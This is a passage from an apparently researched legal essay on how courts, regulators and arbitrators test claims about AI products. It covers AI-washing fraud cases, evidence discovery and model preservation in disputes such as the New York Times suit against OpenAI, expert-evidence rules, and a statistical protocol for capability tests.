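McCormick refused summary judgment on a second claim, that the founders had breached their duties to Kulak as a shareholder. She wrote that the record was "murkier" for the period after he received his shares at the end of November.

Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) evidently describes this ruling by McCormick. Bloomberg Law saw the ruling as a sign that Delaware courts will not always excuse "AI washing" (false or exaggerated claims about one's use of AI) as puffery. That may well prove right, but the word "puffery" does not appear in the opinion. Because the app did not work, McCormick did not have to decide how much exaggeration the law allows about a working app.

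### The people behind Nate

Nate promised that its app would complete a purchase on any shopping website after a single tap. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) alleges in a complaint that Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI did this without human involvement. Federal prosecutors have charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud over the same conduct. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

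In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger for the app's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that success ranged "from 93% to 97%", and was above 99% for the company's target customers and the sites they used most. He said the lower range covered only "the automation piece", excluded problems such as declined cards and sold-out goods, and assumed users who represented the entire world. The SEC alleges that workers were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time.

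Saniger's lawyers could use those conditions to argue that he was estimating how the software would perform for an imaginary population, rather than reporting its results. But the investor had asked about "today", so under that reading his answer was evasive at best.

The most striking evidence is a Slack message from June 2021, in which an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". It was sent more than 15 months after the email, so it bears most directly on the second round of investment, which closed the same month. For the first round, the SEC relies largely on what Nate's engineers had been telling Saniger. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Saniger also restricted access to a dashboard that showed the automation rate, and justified this by calling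 the data a trade secret.

Investors did try the app, and a test purchase by an employee of one fund appeared to work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure that purchases went through, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose later orders they should complete quickly. A tester who sees only the finished order cannot tell whether software or a person completed it.

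A trial might still raise questions about the technology. In autumn 2021 Nate's engineers built "bots", simpler programs that worked only on websites they had been trained on, and the app began to complete a significant portion of purchases automatically. Saniger had told investors that Nate did not use bots. Prosecutors also allege that its AI never learned to complete purchases "consistently". Jurors could therefore have to decide whether a bot counts as AI, or how often the AI would have to succeed to be consistent. Neither question would matter for statements made before the bots existed if the automation rate was then near zero.

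*The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls this the first case over AI disclosures to proceed towards trial instead of settling. It lists a conference in the criminal case for 5 November 2026. There were no reports of a verdict, dismissal or plea agreement by early December. The criminal case and the SEC's civil case could end differently, because the SEC faces a lower standard of proof.

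Other cases ended in a guilty plea or a settlement. Kubient told investors, in documents for its stock market launch, that its AI had prevented about 300 percent more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged, in Quinn Emanuel's summary, that the company had analysed "no actual data". The chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day. Prosecutors described the crime as an accounting fraud, so the plea doesn't show how well the software could have detected advertising fraud. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, settled with the SEC in 2024 over their claims about AI, paying $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

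Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports on one similar dispute, though the software may not have used AI. In August 2026 a California jury found that a founder had deceived investors by claiming that an automatic trading platform was already running. His co-founder testified against him under a plea agreement so, as in *Kulak*, someone from inside the company could say whether the product existed.

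### What 98.3 percent meant

Workado's case is the only one of the five with proper test results for the product. The company sold a tool for detecting text written by AI, with a paid version at $49 a month, and advertised it as 98.3 percent accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that the company had neither built nor tested the model behind the tool. Students in Norway had created the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it online with their results.

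The students had trained the model on summaries of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its figure from their tests on academic text. Its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and it advertised the tool for text from several AI models besides ChatGPT. On non-academic text, some written by people and some by AI, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and the model caught only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts.

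These two figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the model labels correctly, while the 53.2 percent covers only texts by AI. If both figures come from a single test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model's success rate on human texts, h, must satisfy

(53.2 + h) ÷ 2 = 74.5,

so h is 95.8 percent. The same detector would then have very different accuracy for different customers.

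| Share of submitted texts written by AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 74.5% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 100% | 53% |

The complaint fairly compares the tool to a coin toss for someone who submits only AI-written text. The comparison would be unfair for a teacher, who would wrongly accuse half of all honest students by tossing a coin but about 4 percent by using this model. The FTC blurred this distinction in a press release that gave 53 percent as the accuracy on general-purpose text. An expert who made the same mistake in court would be challenged on it in cross-examination. Workado's claim was still far too high for every kind of customer in the table.

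American advertising law requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC did not have to establish the true figure. Its complaint alleged that Workado's claim was false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time", and a regulator can win on the last ground without running the model. This rule suits AI better than fraud law does, because the seller no longer benefits when its claims are hard to test. Someone still has to decide what evidence is good enough.

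The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, requires Workado to have evidence before it advertises how well its detector works. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Workado must also keep the test data and protocols, records of how it separated test data from training data, and its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected uses. The last requirement directly addresses the mistake over academic text.

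Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tools to independent testers, but the agency declined. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online, but the final order omits it, so customers still can't check the company's evidence themselves. Because Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, no judge examined the students' tests or heard a defence of them.

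### Tesla's names for its driver assistance

Tesla did fight the accusation by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers. Administrative judge Juliet Cox held five days of hearings in July 2025, according to Hot Air's *California judge threatens to shut down Tesla sales and production* (2025). She found the names misleading and recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department adopted her decision in December but gave Tesla time to correct the problem before any penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

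The suspension never took effect because the department decided in February 2026 that Tesla had done enough to avoid it, according to ClickOrlando's *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026). The company now describes Full Self-Driving as "supervised", and Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reports that it stopped using the Autopilot brand in California.

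Tesla told owners that they had to supervise the system, so both sides could agree about what the cars did and still disagree about whether the names were misleading. Cox had to decide what the names would lead a buyer to believe, and she would probably have reached the same conclusion whether drivers had to intervene every ten miles or every thousand.

Tesla's sales contracts require most customers who paid for the self-driving package to use private arbitration, so any awards are hard to find. In August 2025, however, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed California buyers not bound by an arbitration clause to sue as a group. One issue they shared was whether the cars' sensors were good enough for the cars to drive themselves. To decide that, a court would need engineering evidence about what the hardware could support, including with software that Tesla had not yet written.

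### When the product partly works

Shareholders are suing over AI more often. The consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel. These are counts of new lawsuits, so they do not show how many complaints had merit. As more companies sell AI that really works, more of these suits are likely to be about how well it works.

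The decided cases offer limited help with measuring what a working AI product can do. In *Kulak*, and in the government's account of Nate, the decisive evidence is that the product did not exist or that people were doing the work. Courts can use such evidence to expose a false claim about the present, but these cases don't establish whether courts could measure a capable model. Regulators and investors have good reason to start with the easiest cases, and a seller whose product mostly works may settle before a judge sees any test results.

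Courts will decide some of the harder cases on internal records. Suppose a start-up's founder told an investor that its software could draft 95 percent of contracts without help, while his own dashboard showed the true figure, 70 percent. The dashboard will probably be enough to prove the overstatement, and the court need not test the software again.

The founder may instead have honestly believed the 95 percent figure because his engineers had measured it on 200 simple contracts, while the investor's expert measures 70 percent on real customers' contracts. Even if the judge prefers the expert's figure, the fraud claim will probably fail in that case, because the founder neither knew that his statement was false nor ignored an obvious risk that it was. A court can therefore often decide a fraud claim without measuring the product, because the seller's records reveal whether the seller knew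 the truth, and the claim fails if the seller was honestly mistaken. In the dispute over the sale of Auris, for example, the court found fraud based on what Johnson & Johnson had known about a patient's death, and did not have to work out how well the instrument performed.

If the founder had instead given a warranty in the investment agreement that, on the day of signing, the software drafted 95 percent of contracts without help, his honesty would be no defence. The judge would have to decide whether to measure the software on the simple contracts or the real ones, decide how much editing counts as help, and determine the percentage. To measure it, the experts would need the version of the software that existed on that day, which the start-up may have replaced several times since.

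## Getting access to the model and preserving the version in dispute

The start-up in that example controls almost all the evidence its investor would need to prove what the old software could do, including the software itself, the engineers' tests and the records of which contracts needed help. An expert can use this evidence only if the start-up has kept it and the investor can obtain it.

### Asking a court for the other side's evidence

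In American courts, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, inspect its equipment and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the evidence must be relevant to a claim or defence and the request proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the cost of a request against its likely benefit, and consider how much money is at stake and which side has better access to the facts. Many other countries allow far less. Courts in much of continental Europe expect a party to identify the particular document it wants, which is hard for someone who has never seen the developer's files.

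In the invoice dispute, running the 1 March release on 1,000 invoices would cost at most $50 under the contract's limit of five cents per invoice. A judge would be unlikely to find that disproportionate when the company wants $900,000 back. Producing all the developer's training data would cost much more. The data might reveal that the test invoices had leaked into training, but a judge would probably want some sign of a leak before ordering the developer to produce it.

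A developer can't usually refuse a request just because the material is a trade secret. The judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see the material and forbids its use outside the case. For the most sensitive items, the order often gives access only to the opposing company's outside lawyers and experts, not its own staff. This protects the secret, but the company then has to rely on an expert whose evidence it can't see. In patent cases, experts have long read source code (the instructions that programmers write) on a computer with no internet connection.

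### What arbitrators can order

Arbitrators have little power over outsiders and cannot punish a party for contempt. If a party disobeys an order, the arbitrator can hold this against it in the award.

JAMS (2024), a large American arbitration organisation, has published rules for AI disputes. According to Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?*, they are in many respects identical to its general rules, but they treat the inspection of AI systems differently. A party that has to disclose a model, its training data or its hardware need only make them available to one or more experts, in a secured environment that it sets up. The experts may not transmit or remove materials or information. If both sides ask, the arbitrator appoints an expert, preferably from JAMS's list, and the parties share the cost.

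The rules also keep the rest of the process short. Each side can question one witness before the hearing, unless the arbitrator allows more, and can request only directly relevant documents. The hearing should begin within 135 days of the preliminary conference, though the arbitrator can extend the deadline for good cause.

These rules suit a developer with valuable secrets better than they suit its customer. They don't specify whether an expert may run new tests or only look at the system, or who pays for the computing power. Read literally, the ban on removing "information" would stop an expert from taking out even a test score. An arbitrator would surely allow a report, but the parties should agree on this beforehand. The rules also excuse a party from searching backup storage unless the other side shows a "compelling need", and a developer may well keep its old logs there.

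The rules are more helpful to the customer on preservation. JAMS normally appoints an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and that arbitrator could order a developer to keep a release it was about to delete. If the developer disobeys an order, the arbitrator can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer's case.

### Justifying a request for evidence nobody has seen

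A party seeking evidence often has to justify its request with facts that only that evidence would reveal. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, call this a "Catch-22". They examined 13 disputes, or groups of related disputes, over AI and older automated systems. They found them by starting with cases they already knew and following the citations, so their study is a good guide to how such disputes proceed but not to how often each side wins.

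*Mobley v. Workday* is one of their examples. Job applicants who allege that Workday's screening software discriminates asked for the data the company had used to check it for bias. Workday replied that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. The applicants pointed out that Workday's own fact sheet described statistical tests for bias, but the court accepted the company's answer. When they asked for records of how the software had scored applicants, Workday said these belonged to the employers who used it, and the employers referred the applicants back to Workday. The logistics company could be sent back and forth in the same way if its developer had rented a model from someone else.

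The longest series of court refusals to order disclosure concerns TrueAllele, a program that analyses samples containing several people's DNA. It estimates how much more likely the DNA evidence is if a suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not. Defendants have repeatedly asked to inspect its source code. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings with disputes over access to the code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

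Courts have reached opposite results on whether to order disclosure of a program's code. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court overturned a disclosure order. The court thought the defence's expert had less need for the code because she had shown that she understood the program's method from patents and published articles. But a description of a method does not show whether the programmers implemented it correctly.

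In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, under a protective order. The prosecution relied on 36 studies supporting the program's reliability, but the developer or law enforcement agencies had carried out 35 of them, and all 36 predated the version used in the case. The defence could also cite FST, a similar program whose owner had been ordered by another court to disclose its code. An audit of that code had found that FST silently left out some of the DNA data. Pickett's lawyers could explain what they might find in TrueAllele only because someone else had already won access to a comparable program.

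TrueAllele's developer had offered the defence's expert an inspection, but the expert would have had to work under video surveillance at the prosecutor's office, take notes by hand, carry $3 million of insurance and accept an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible.

The 21 refusals concern a single program, and most come from criminal cases, so they are only a rough guide to AI contract disputes. Source code is also less useful for a frontier model. An expert can find a faulty rule by reading TrueAllele's code, but nobody can tell from a language model's weights (the billions of numbers it learned in training) whether it can extract the total from an invoice. A party in a capability dispute should therefore usually ask to run the model.

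A party needs more than permission to run a model. Cen and colleagues list seven things that a developer typically has and its opponent lacks: the model, its data, internal documentation, logs of its use, expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the software and equipment for running and analysing models). Courts tend to concentrate on the first four. In a case about a program that rated Houston's teachers, the teachers' expert received much of the code but could not reproduce any of the scores, because each depended on data about every other teacher.

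The same study argues, more hopefully, that one kind of access can often replace another. A developer that refuses to hand over its weights could instead give its opponent detailed documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests on the developer's machines. The judge can then ask what the opponent needs to prove and which combination of access would let it do so at the least risk.

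### The New York Times and OpenAI's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT. Other publishers brought similar suits, and the court now handles them together. The case is about copyright, but the parties also dispute how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. OpenAI has called such reproduction "a rare bug". Most of the evidence is on OpenAI's computers.

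#### The search machines

In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data for the publishers' articles. It offered to let the publishers' experts search the data on computers it controlled in San Francisco. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In November, after their team had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased all the programs and search results on one of the two machines. The recovered data lacked the original folders and file names, so the publishers could not use it to determine where their articles had been used. OpenAI blamed the way the machines had been handled.

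OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching, looking for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. According to Cen and colleagues, this could miss paraphrases and some copies on other websites.

#### The conversations

The parties argued longer over ChatGPT's logs, which record users' prompts and its responses. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles evidence disputes in the case, and District Judge Sidney Stein reviews her rulings.

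| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete |
| September 2025 | The duty ends, except for accounts linked to certain web domains |
| November 2025 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations without users' identities |
| January 2026 | Stein upholds the production order |
| March 2026 | Wang orders OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations |

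Law360's *OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI called the first order an "unprecedented" privacy violation because it covered chats that users wanted to delete. When Wang ordered production, she relied on three privacy safeguards, according to the National Law Review: a sample of 20 million from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order.

OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected this and Stein agreed with her. Wang's decision also made statistical sense, because nobody can work out how often a model does something from a file that contains only the times it did.

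The 88 million conversations date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Later logs would not show what the model produced without the filter. In the same ruling, quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Wang found that OpenAI's designated witness had not been properly prepared to testify.

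That witness testified again in April 2026. In July the News Plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI could search its data all along, had done so even before the first lawsuit, and had deleted or compressed billions of conversations. They want the court to find that the logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, and to bar OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations in its defence. Much of the testimony they cite is blacked out in the public version. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). No ruling on the request had been reported by early December. In early November the publishers and OpenAI were still waiting for a decision on fair use, the main legal question, according to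 Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced about 5 percent of the sample, over a million conversations, because it had deleted the originals. Whether this matters depends on how rare the disputed behaviour is. Suppose that 1 percent of the 19 million remaining conversations reproduce an article, or 190,000. If none of the missing million did so, the rate for the original sample was 0.95 percent. If all of them did, it was

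(190,000 + 1,000,000) ÷ 20,000,000 = 5.95 percent.

Both extremes are unlikely, but people who delete their chats may well use ChatGPT differently from people who keep them. A loss of 5 percent would hardly affect a finding about something that happens in half of all conversations.

### Which parts of an AI system to preserve

Customers buy a model together with software and settings that affect its answers. A developer can change any of these without changing the product's name.

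| Part | What it is | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | The experts test a different model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions added to every request | The old instructions told the model to leave doubtful fields blank, and the new ones tell it to guess |
| Tools | Software the model can use, such as a search engine | The model loses an ability, or gets today's search results |
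| Safety filters | Programs that block some requests or answers | A new filter hides what the model could do |
| Sampling settings | Controls on randomness and the length of answers | The score changes although the model has not |
| Logs | Records of requests, answers and versions | Nobody can show how the system performed in real use |

Tools can be the hardest part to preserve because other companies may run them. In the *Times* case, the version of Microsoft's Bing search index that the publishers wanted no longer existed because the index changes constantly.

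A model's weights are cheap to store. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which costs about $40 a month at typical cloud prices. Running an old frontier model is much more expensive, since the developer must set aside many advanced chips and maintain outdated software. A court should therefore be sceptical of a developer that says it could not afford to keep a copy, but more sympathetic to one that asks the other side to share the cost of running it.

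An unannounced update can make a fact impossible to prove. Suppose the invoice developer replaces its model on 10 April under the same name and deletes the old one. The logistics company measures 88 percent on 20 April, while the developer's own March test, on easier invoices, shows 96 percent. Neither result shows how the old model would have done on the company's invoices on 31 March. Nobody can now run that test, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

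If the company kept the March invoices and the model's answers to them, however, an accountant can check the answers without the model. Logs may be as good as the model itself for settling what it did, but they are worse evidence of what it could do, because they can't show whether a better prompt would have worked. A regulator who wants to know whether a retired model could have helped an amateur attack a power network would need the model itself.

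### When the evidence is gone

American law requires a party to preserve relevant evidence once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the developer deleted the March model before anyone complained, it probably did nothing wrong. A customer who suspects a problem should therefore write to the developer at once, name the release and list all six parts from the table. An engineer asked to keep "all relevant documents" might not think of the system prompt.

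Rule 37(e) governs the loss of electronic evidence in federal court. It applies if a party had a duty to keep the evidence but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the evidence can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to cure the harm, such as barring the developer from relying on its own March test. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against the developer, only if the developer meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. The Delaware Court of Chancery can also impose these harsher penalties for reckless loss.

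Intent is hard to prove against a company that routinely retires old models. Intent matters less if the company has disobeyed a court order, because the judge can then treat disputed facts as established under a different part of Rule 37. This is one reason to ask for a preservation order early, and why the publishers rely heavily on Wang's order of May 2025.

An adverse inference is more useful when the disputed claim is precise. A judge can assume that the March model scored below 95 percent on the company's invoices. If the contract promised only "human-level" performance, the judge would have to decide what that meant before assuming the model fell short.

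### A buyer who wants to test an unreleased model

Suppose a software company pays an AI developer $30 million for early access to the developer's next frontier model. The developer guarantees that by 30 June the model will complete at least 60 percent of 200 maintenance tasks, with one attempt at each. The developer reports a score of 64 percent, then postpones the release for safety reasons. A former employee tells the buyer that the developer had counted the best of five attempts at each task. The buyer sues for a refund and demands a copy of the model.

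Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for such requests. No court has to follow it, but it draws on existing rules on relevance and proportionality.

The judge first compares what each side has under the seven headings. The request fails if the buyer can already prove its case, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has. Here the buyer has only a reported score and a rumour, while the June model and its logs would let an expert count the attempts, so the request passes this step. This step has a gap, because a developer that had destroyed the June model and its logs could argue that nobody can prove the claim any more. The judge would then have to turn to the rules on lost evidence.

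Next, the judge identifies the minimum access that would let the buyer reproduce the basis of its claim, which in this case means running the June model on the 200 tasks. A request for more than that passes only if

benefit of the request ÷ risk of the request ≥ benefit of the minimum ÷ risk of the minimum.

The benefit is what the access is worth to the buyer, and the risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Cen and colleagues would measure the benefit by what the buyer would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. That works badly for an unreleased model because nobody else sells it. The table instead multiplies the $30 million by how much the access raises the buyer's chance of proving its case. Without any access, that chance is 20 percent. The study avoids this measure because no one can know those chances in advance. A leak would cost the developer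 $2 billion.

| Access | Chance of proof | Benefit | Chance of a leak | Risk | Benefit ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: supervised runs | 70% | $15 million | 0.1% | $2 million | 7.5 |
| Supervised runs and the June logs | 85% | $19.5 million | 0.11% | $2.2 million | 8.9 |
| A copy of the weights | 80% | $18 million | 5% | $100 million | 0.18 |

The buyer should get the supervised runs and the logs, but not the weights. The figures are invented, and a real judge would have little basis for choosing between a 0.1 percent and a 1 percent chance of a leak. Oddly, the formula also makes larger requests easier to justify if the developer persuades the judge that even supervised runs carry a 1 percent risk, because the ratio for the minimum then falls from 7.5 to 0.75. The minimum always passes, however dangerous, because the judge compares it with itself.

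In the last step, the developer can propose a safer alternative if it is equally useful for proving the claim and its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as good. The developer's own summary of the June test would not qualify, since the buyer could not check how many attempts the developer had counted. The complete logs might, because an expert could use them to score the first attempt at each task without access to the model. If the logs have gaps, a supervised rerun could fill them. A developer that values secrecy above all else can refuse access and accept an adverse inference, which in this case would probably cost it $30 million.

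### Meeting the developer's concerns

Developers have good reasons to refuse to hand over a frontier model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without paying and strip out its safeguards, and a court order can't undo the damage if the weights are stolen. An unreleased model may not have its filters yet, so even a tester could misuse it. Logs may contain details of users' medical or legal problems. The buyer also has reason to keep its test tasks secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them.

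Supervised testing on the developer's premises keeps the weights there. The buyer's expert runs the agreed tasks while the developer's staff watch for misuse, and only the scores and an agreed record leave the premises. The disputes over TrueAllele and the *Times* searches show how this arrangement can fail. An order should therefore guarantee the expert's access hours and software, require daily backups of the results, and forbid the developer's engineers from changing the machines without notice.

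Alternatively, an outside evaluator can run the test. The buyer gives it the tasks, the developer gives it access to the model, and neither sees the other's secrets. Unless the developer turns off its logging or seals the logs, it will learn the tasks. Both sides also have to trust the evaluator, which may be difficult if the evaluator depends on the developer for other work.

Neither arrangement helps if the model has disappeared. The parties can guard against this with escrow, in which a custodian holds a copy and may release it only under agreed conditions. The deposit should include the other parts of the system and the software needed to run it. Escrow suits a small start-up, which may go bankrupt and whose weights few people would want to steal. It is riskier for a frontier model because a second copy gives thieves another target. The custodian could hold an encrypted copy, with the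 key split between it and the developer so that neither could open the copy alone.

A cheaper method leaves the weights with the developer. On the reference date, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that would change if even one weight changed, and gives it to the buyer. The buyer learns nothing about the model, but an expert can later use the hash to confirm that the file under test is the same one. The hash can't prove that this file was serving customers that day, so a neutral engineer should witness the calculation and compare some of the file's answers with those of the live service. Because the developer could still delete the file, the contract should require the developer to keep it until the deadline for claims has passed and, if it is missing, to prove that the model met the target.

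## Testing the model and weighing the results

Once the parties have a preserved copy of the model, an expert can test it. In an American court, though, the judge may first have to decide whether the test is good enough to count as evidence.

### When a judge will admit a test

In the leading case, two families sued the drug company Merrell Dow, claiming that its morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The lower courts rejected their experts' evidence because scientists did not generally accept the methods behind it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that general acceptance was only one factor to consider, and named four others. Judges use the five factors as a guide rather than a checklist. Since *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a burst tyre, they have screened engineers and other technical experts in the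 same way.

| Daubert factor | Applied to a benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method or result? | Yes, if another laboratory can run the same release on the same tasks |
| Have other experts reviewed it? | Reviewers may have examined the benchmark, but seldom a score for a model released last month |
| What is the error rate? | The statistical margin is easy to calculate; the grader's mistakes need a separate check |
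| Do standards control how people run it? | Only if a written protocol fixes the prompts, tools and attempts |
| Does the field accept it? | Many laboratories may report the score and still distrust it |

Popular benchmarks may do badly on the second and fifth factors. In its latest reviews, announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the research group Epoch AI verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge another four. Eight benchmarks are a small sample, but an expert should check for such a review before relying on a well-known benchmark.

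Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated that the party must show the testimony more likely than not meets all these requirements. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts had been leaving the requirements to the jury, as if they affected only how much weight the evidence deserved. If a developer relies on a benchmark whose answers have leaked, the judge must therefore decide whether the method is reliable before any juror hears the score.

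The last requirement will probably cause the most trouble in AI cases. An expert may run a respected coding benchmark correctly and then conclude from the score that the model can maintain a bank's payment system. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide.

Judges screen expert evidence less strictly when they sit without a jury, and arbitrators usually don't have to follow the rules of evidence at all. Courts in some states, including New York, still ask mainly whether the expert's method is generally accepted.

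### Evidence that an AI system produces

An expert who uses an AI tool must already show that the tool is reliable. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), sees a gap in the rules for witnesses who are not experts. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to the AI's output.

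In a capability dispute, this would matter mainly when one AI model grades another's work. Suppose the coding start-up's office manager brings a printout of a model's grades for 200 software repairs. The manager can confirm that the printout is genuine but does not know how the model produced the grades.

The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. A committee of judges and lawyers published a draft in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought there was no problem to solve yet. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but did not send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that it will be more than three years before any version can take effect. The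 committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the project.

The explanatory note to the revised draft is useful even without the rule because it lists questions for judges to ask: whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have examined it, whether the opponent can access it, and whether anyone can reproduce the output from its records. If nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude it unless validation studies show a low error rate. Nobody can fully explain how a language model marks an answer, so a party that uses one as a grader should measure how often it is wrong.

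### A test protocol

Suppose the sellers of the coding start-up are owed $100 million if its model can complete at least 80 percent of a defined class of software maintenance jobs, and the two sides have agreed to a hidden test. A tester could proceed in this order.

1. Agree on the claim. The parties write down the sentence they want to test. They also state whether the score itself will decide the matter or will only be evidence of a wider ability.
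2. Freeze the model. The tester confirms that the file is the preserved release, with its original instructions, tools and settings. Nobody changes anything until the test is over.
3. Draw hidden tasks. An outsider writes 600 new jobs of the kind the contract describes and picks 200 by lot. Neither side sees them beforehand, and the model can't have met them in training.
4. Fix the tools and attempts. The parties also set limits on time and tokens, and decide what happens if a server crashes. A tester may repeat a crashed run, but must declare the crash before looking at the answer.
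5. Score blind. The graders see the repairs without knowing who or what produced them, mixed with others by human programmers. Two people mark each repair, and a third settles disagreements.
6. Let each side try to elicit more. Each gets the same practice tasks, the same computing budget and a week to find better prompts or tools, followed by one run on the hidden tasks. The tester reports these scores separately from the main one.
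7. Report uncertainty. The report gives the margin of error, every run (including abandoned ones) and any task the tester excluded, with the reason.

If the parties wait until they have seen the scores to decide how many attempts to allow, each will favour the rule under which it wins. Agreeing on a protocol also prompts them to raise objections before the test, which is when Newman should have raised his objections about the energy machine.

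The practice tasks in step 6 must differ from the hidden ones. Otherwise a side could adjust its prompt until it happened to suit those 200 jobs, and the score would be a poor guide to performance on the next job. The score that counts depends on how much effort the contract or regulation assumes.

Hand grading is affordable in a case of this size. If two graders each review 200 repairs, spend half an hour on each repair, and charge $150 an hour, the grading will cost $30,000.

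### What 164 passes in 200 tasks prove

Suppose the model completes 164 of the 200 jobs, or 82 percent. The contract requires that the model *can* complete 80 percent of such jobs, and the 200 jobs are only a sample. A different sample might have produced 158 passes (79 percent) or 170 (85 percent). If the contract had instead required a score of 80 percent on this test, the result alone would have settled the dispute in the sellers' favor.

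Statisticians measure this variation with the standard error, which for a success rate is

√(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.027.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result, so here it runs from about 77 to 87 percent. If the tester repeated the procedure many times with fresh jobs, about 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

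The buyer's expert will point out that the interval includes rates below 80 percent, so the result is not "statistically significant". That is correct, but the preponderance standard requires only a probability above 50 percent. Scientists demand 95 percent confidence because they would rather miss a discovery than announce a false one. If the judge starts with no reason to favour one success rate over another, 164 passes make it about 74 percent likely that the true rate is at least 80 percent. So the sellers should win, even though they bear the burden of proof. They would probably lose under the "clear and convincing" standard.

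The 74 percent depends on that neutral starting point. If customers' records show that the model completed 70 percent of similar jobs last month, the judge has reason to be more doubtful.

A larger test would narrow the interval. For an observed score of 82 percent to put the whole interval above 80, the tester would need

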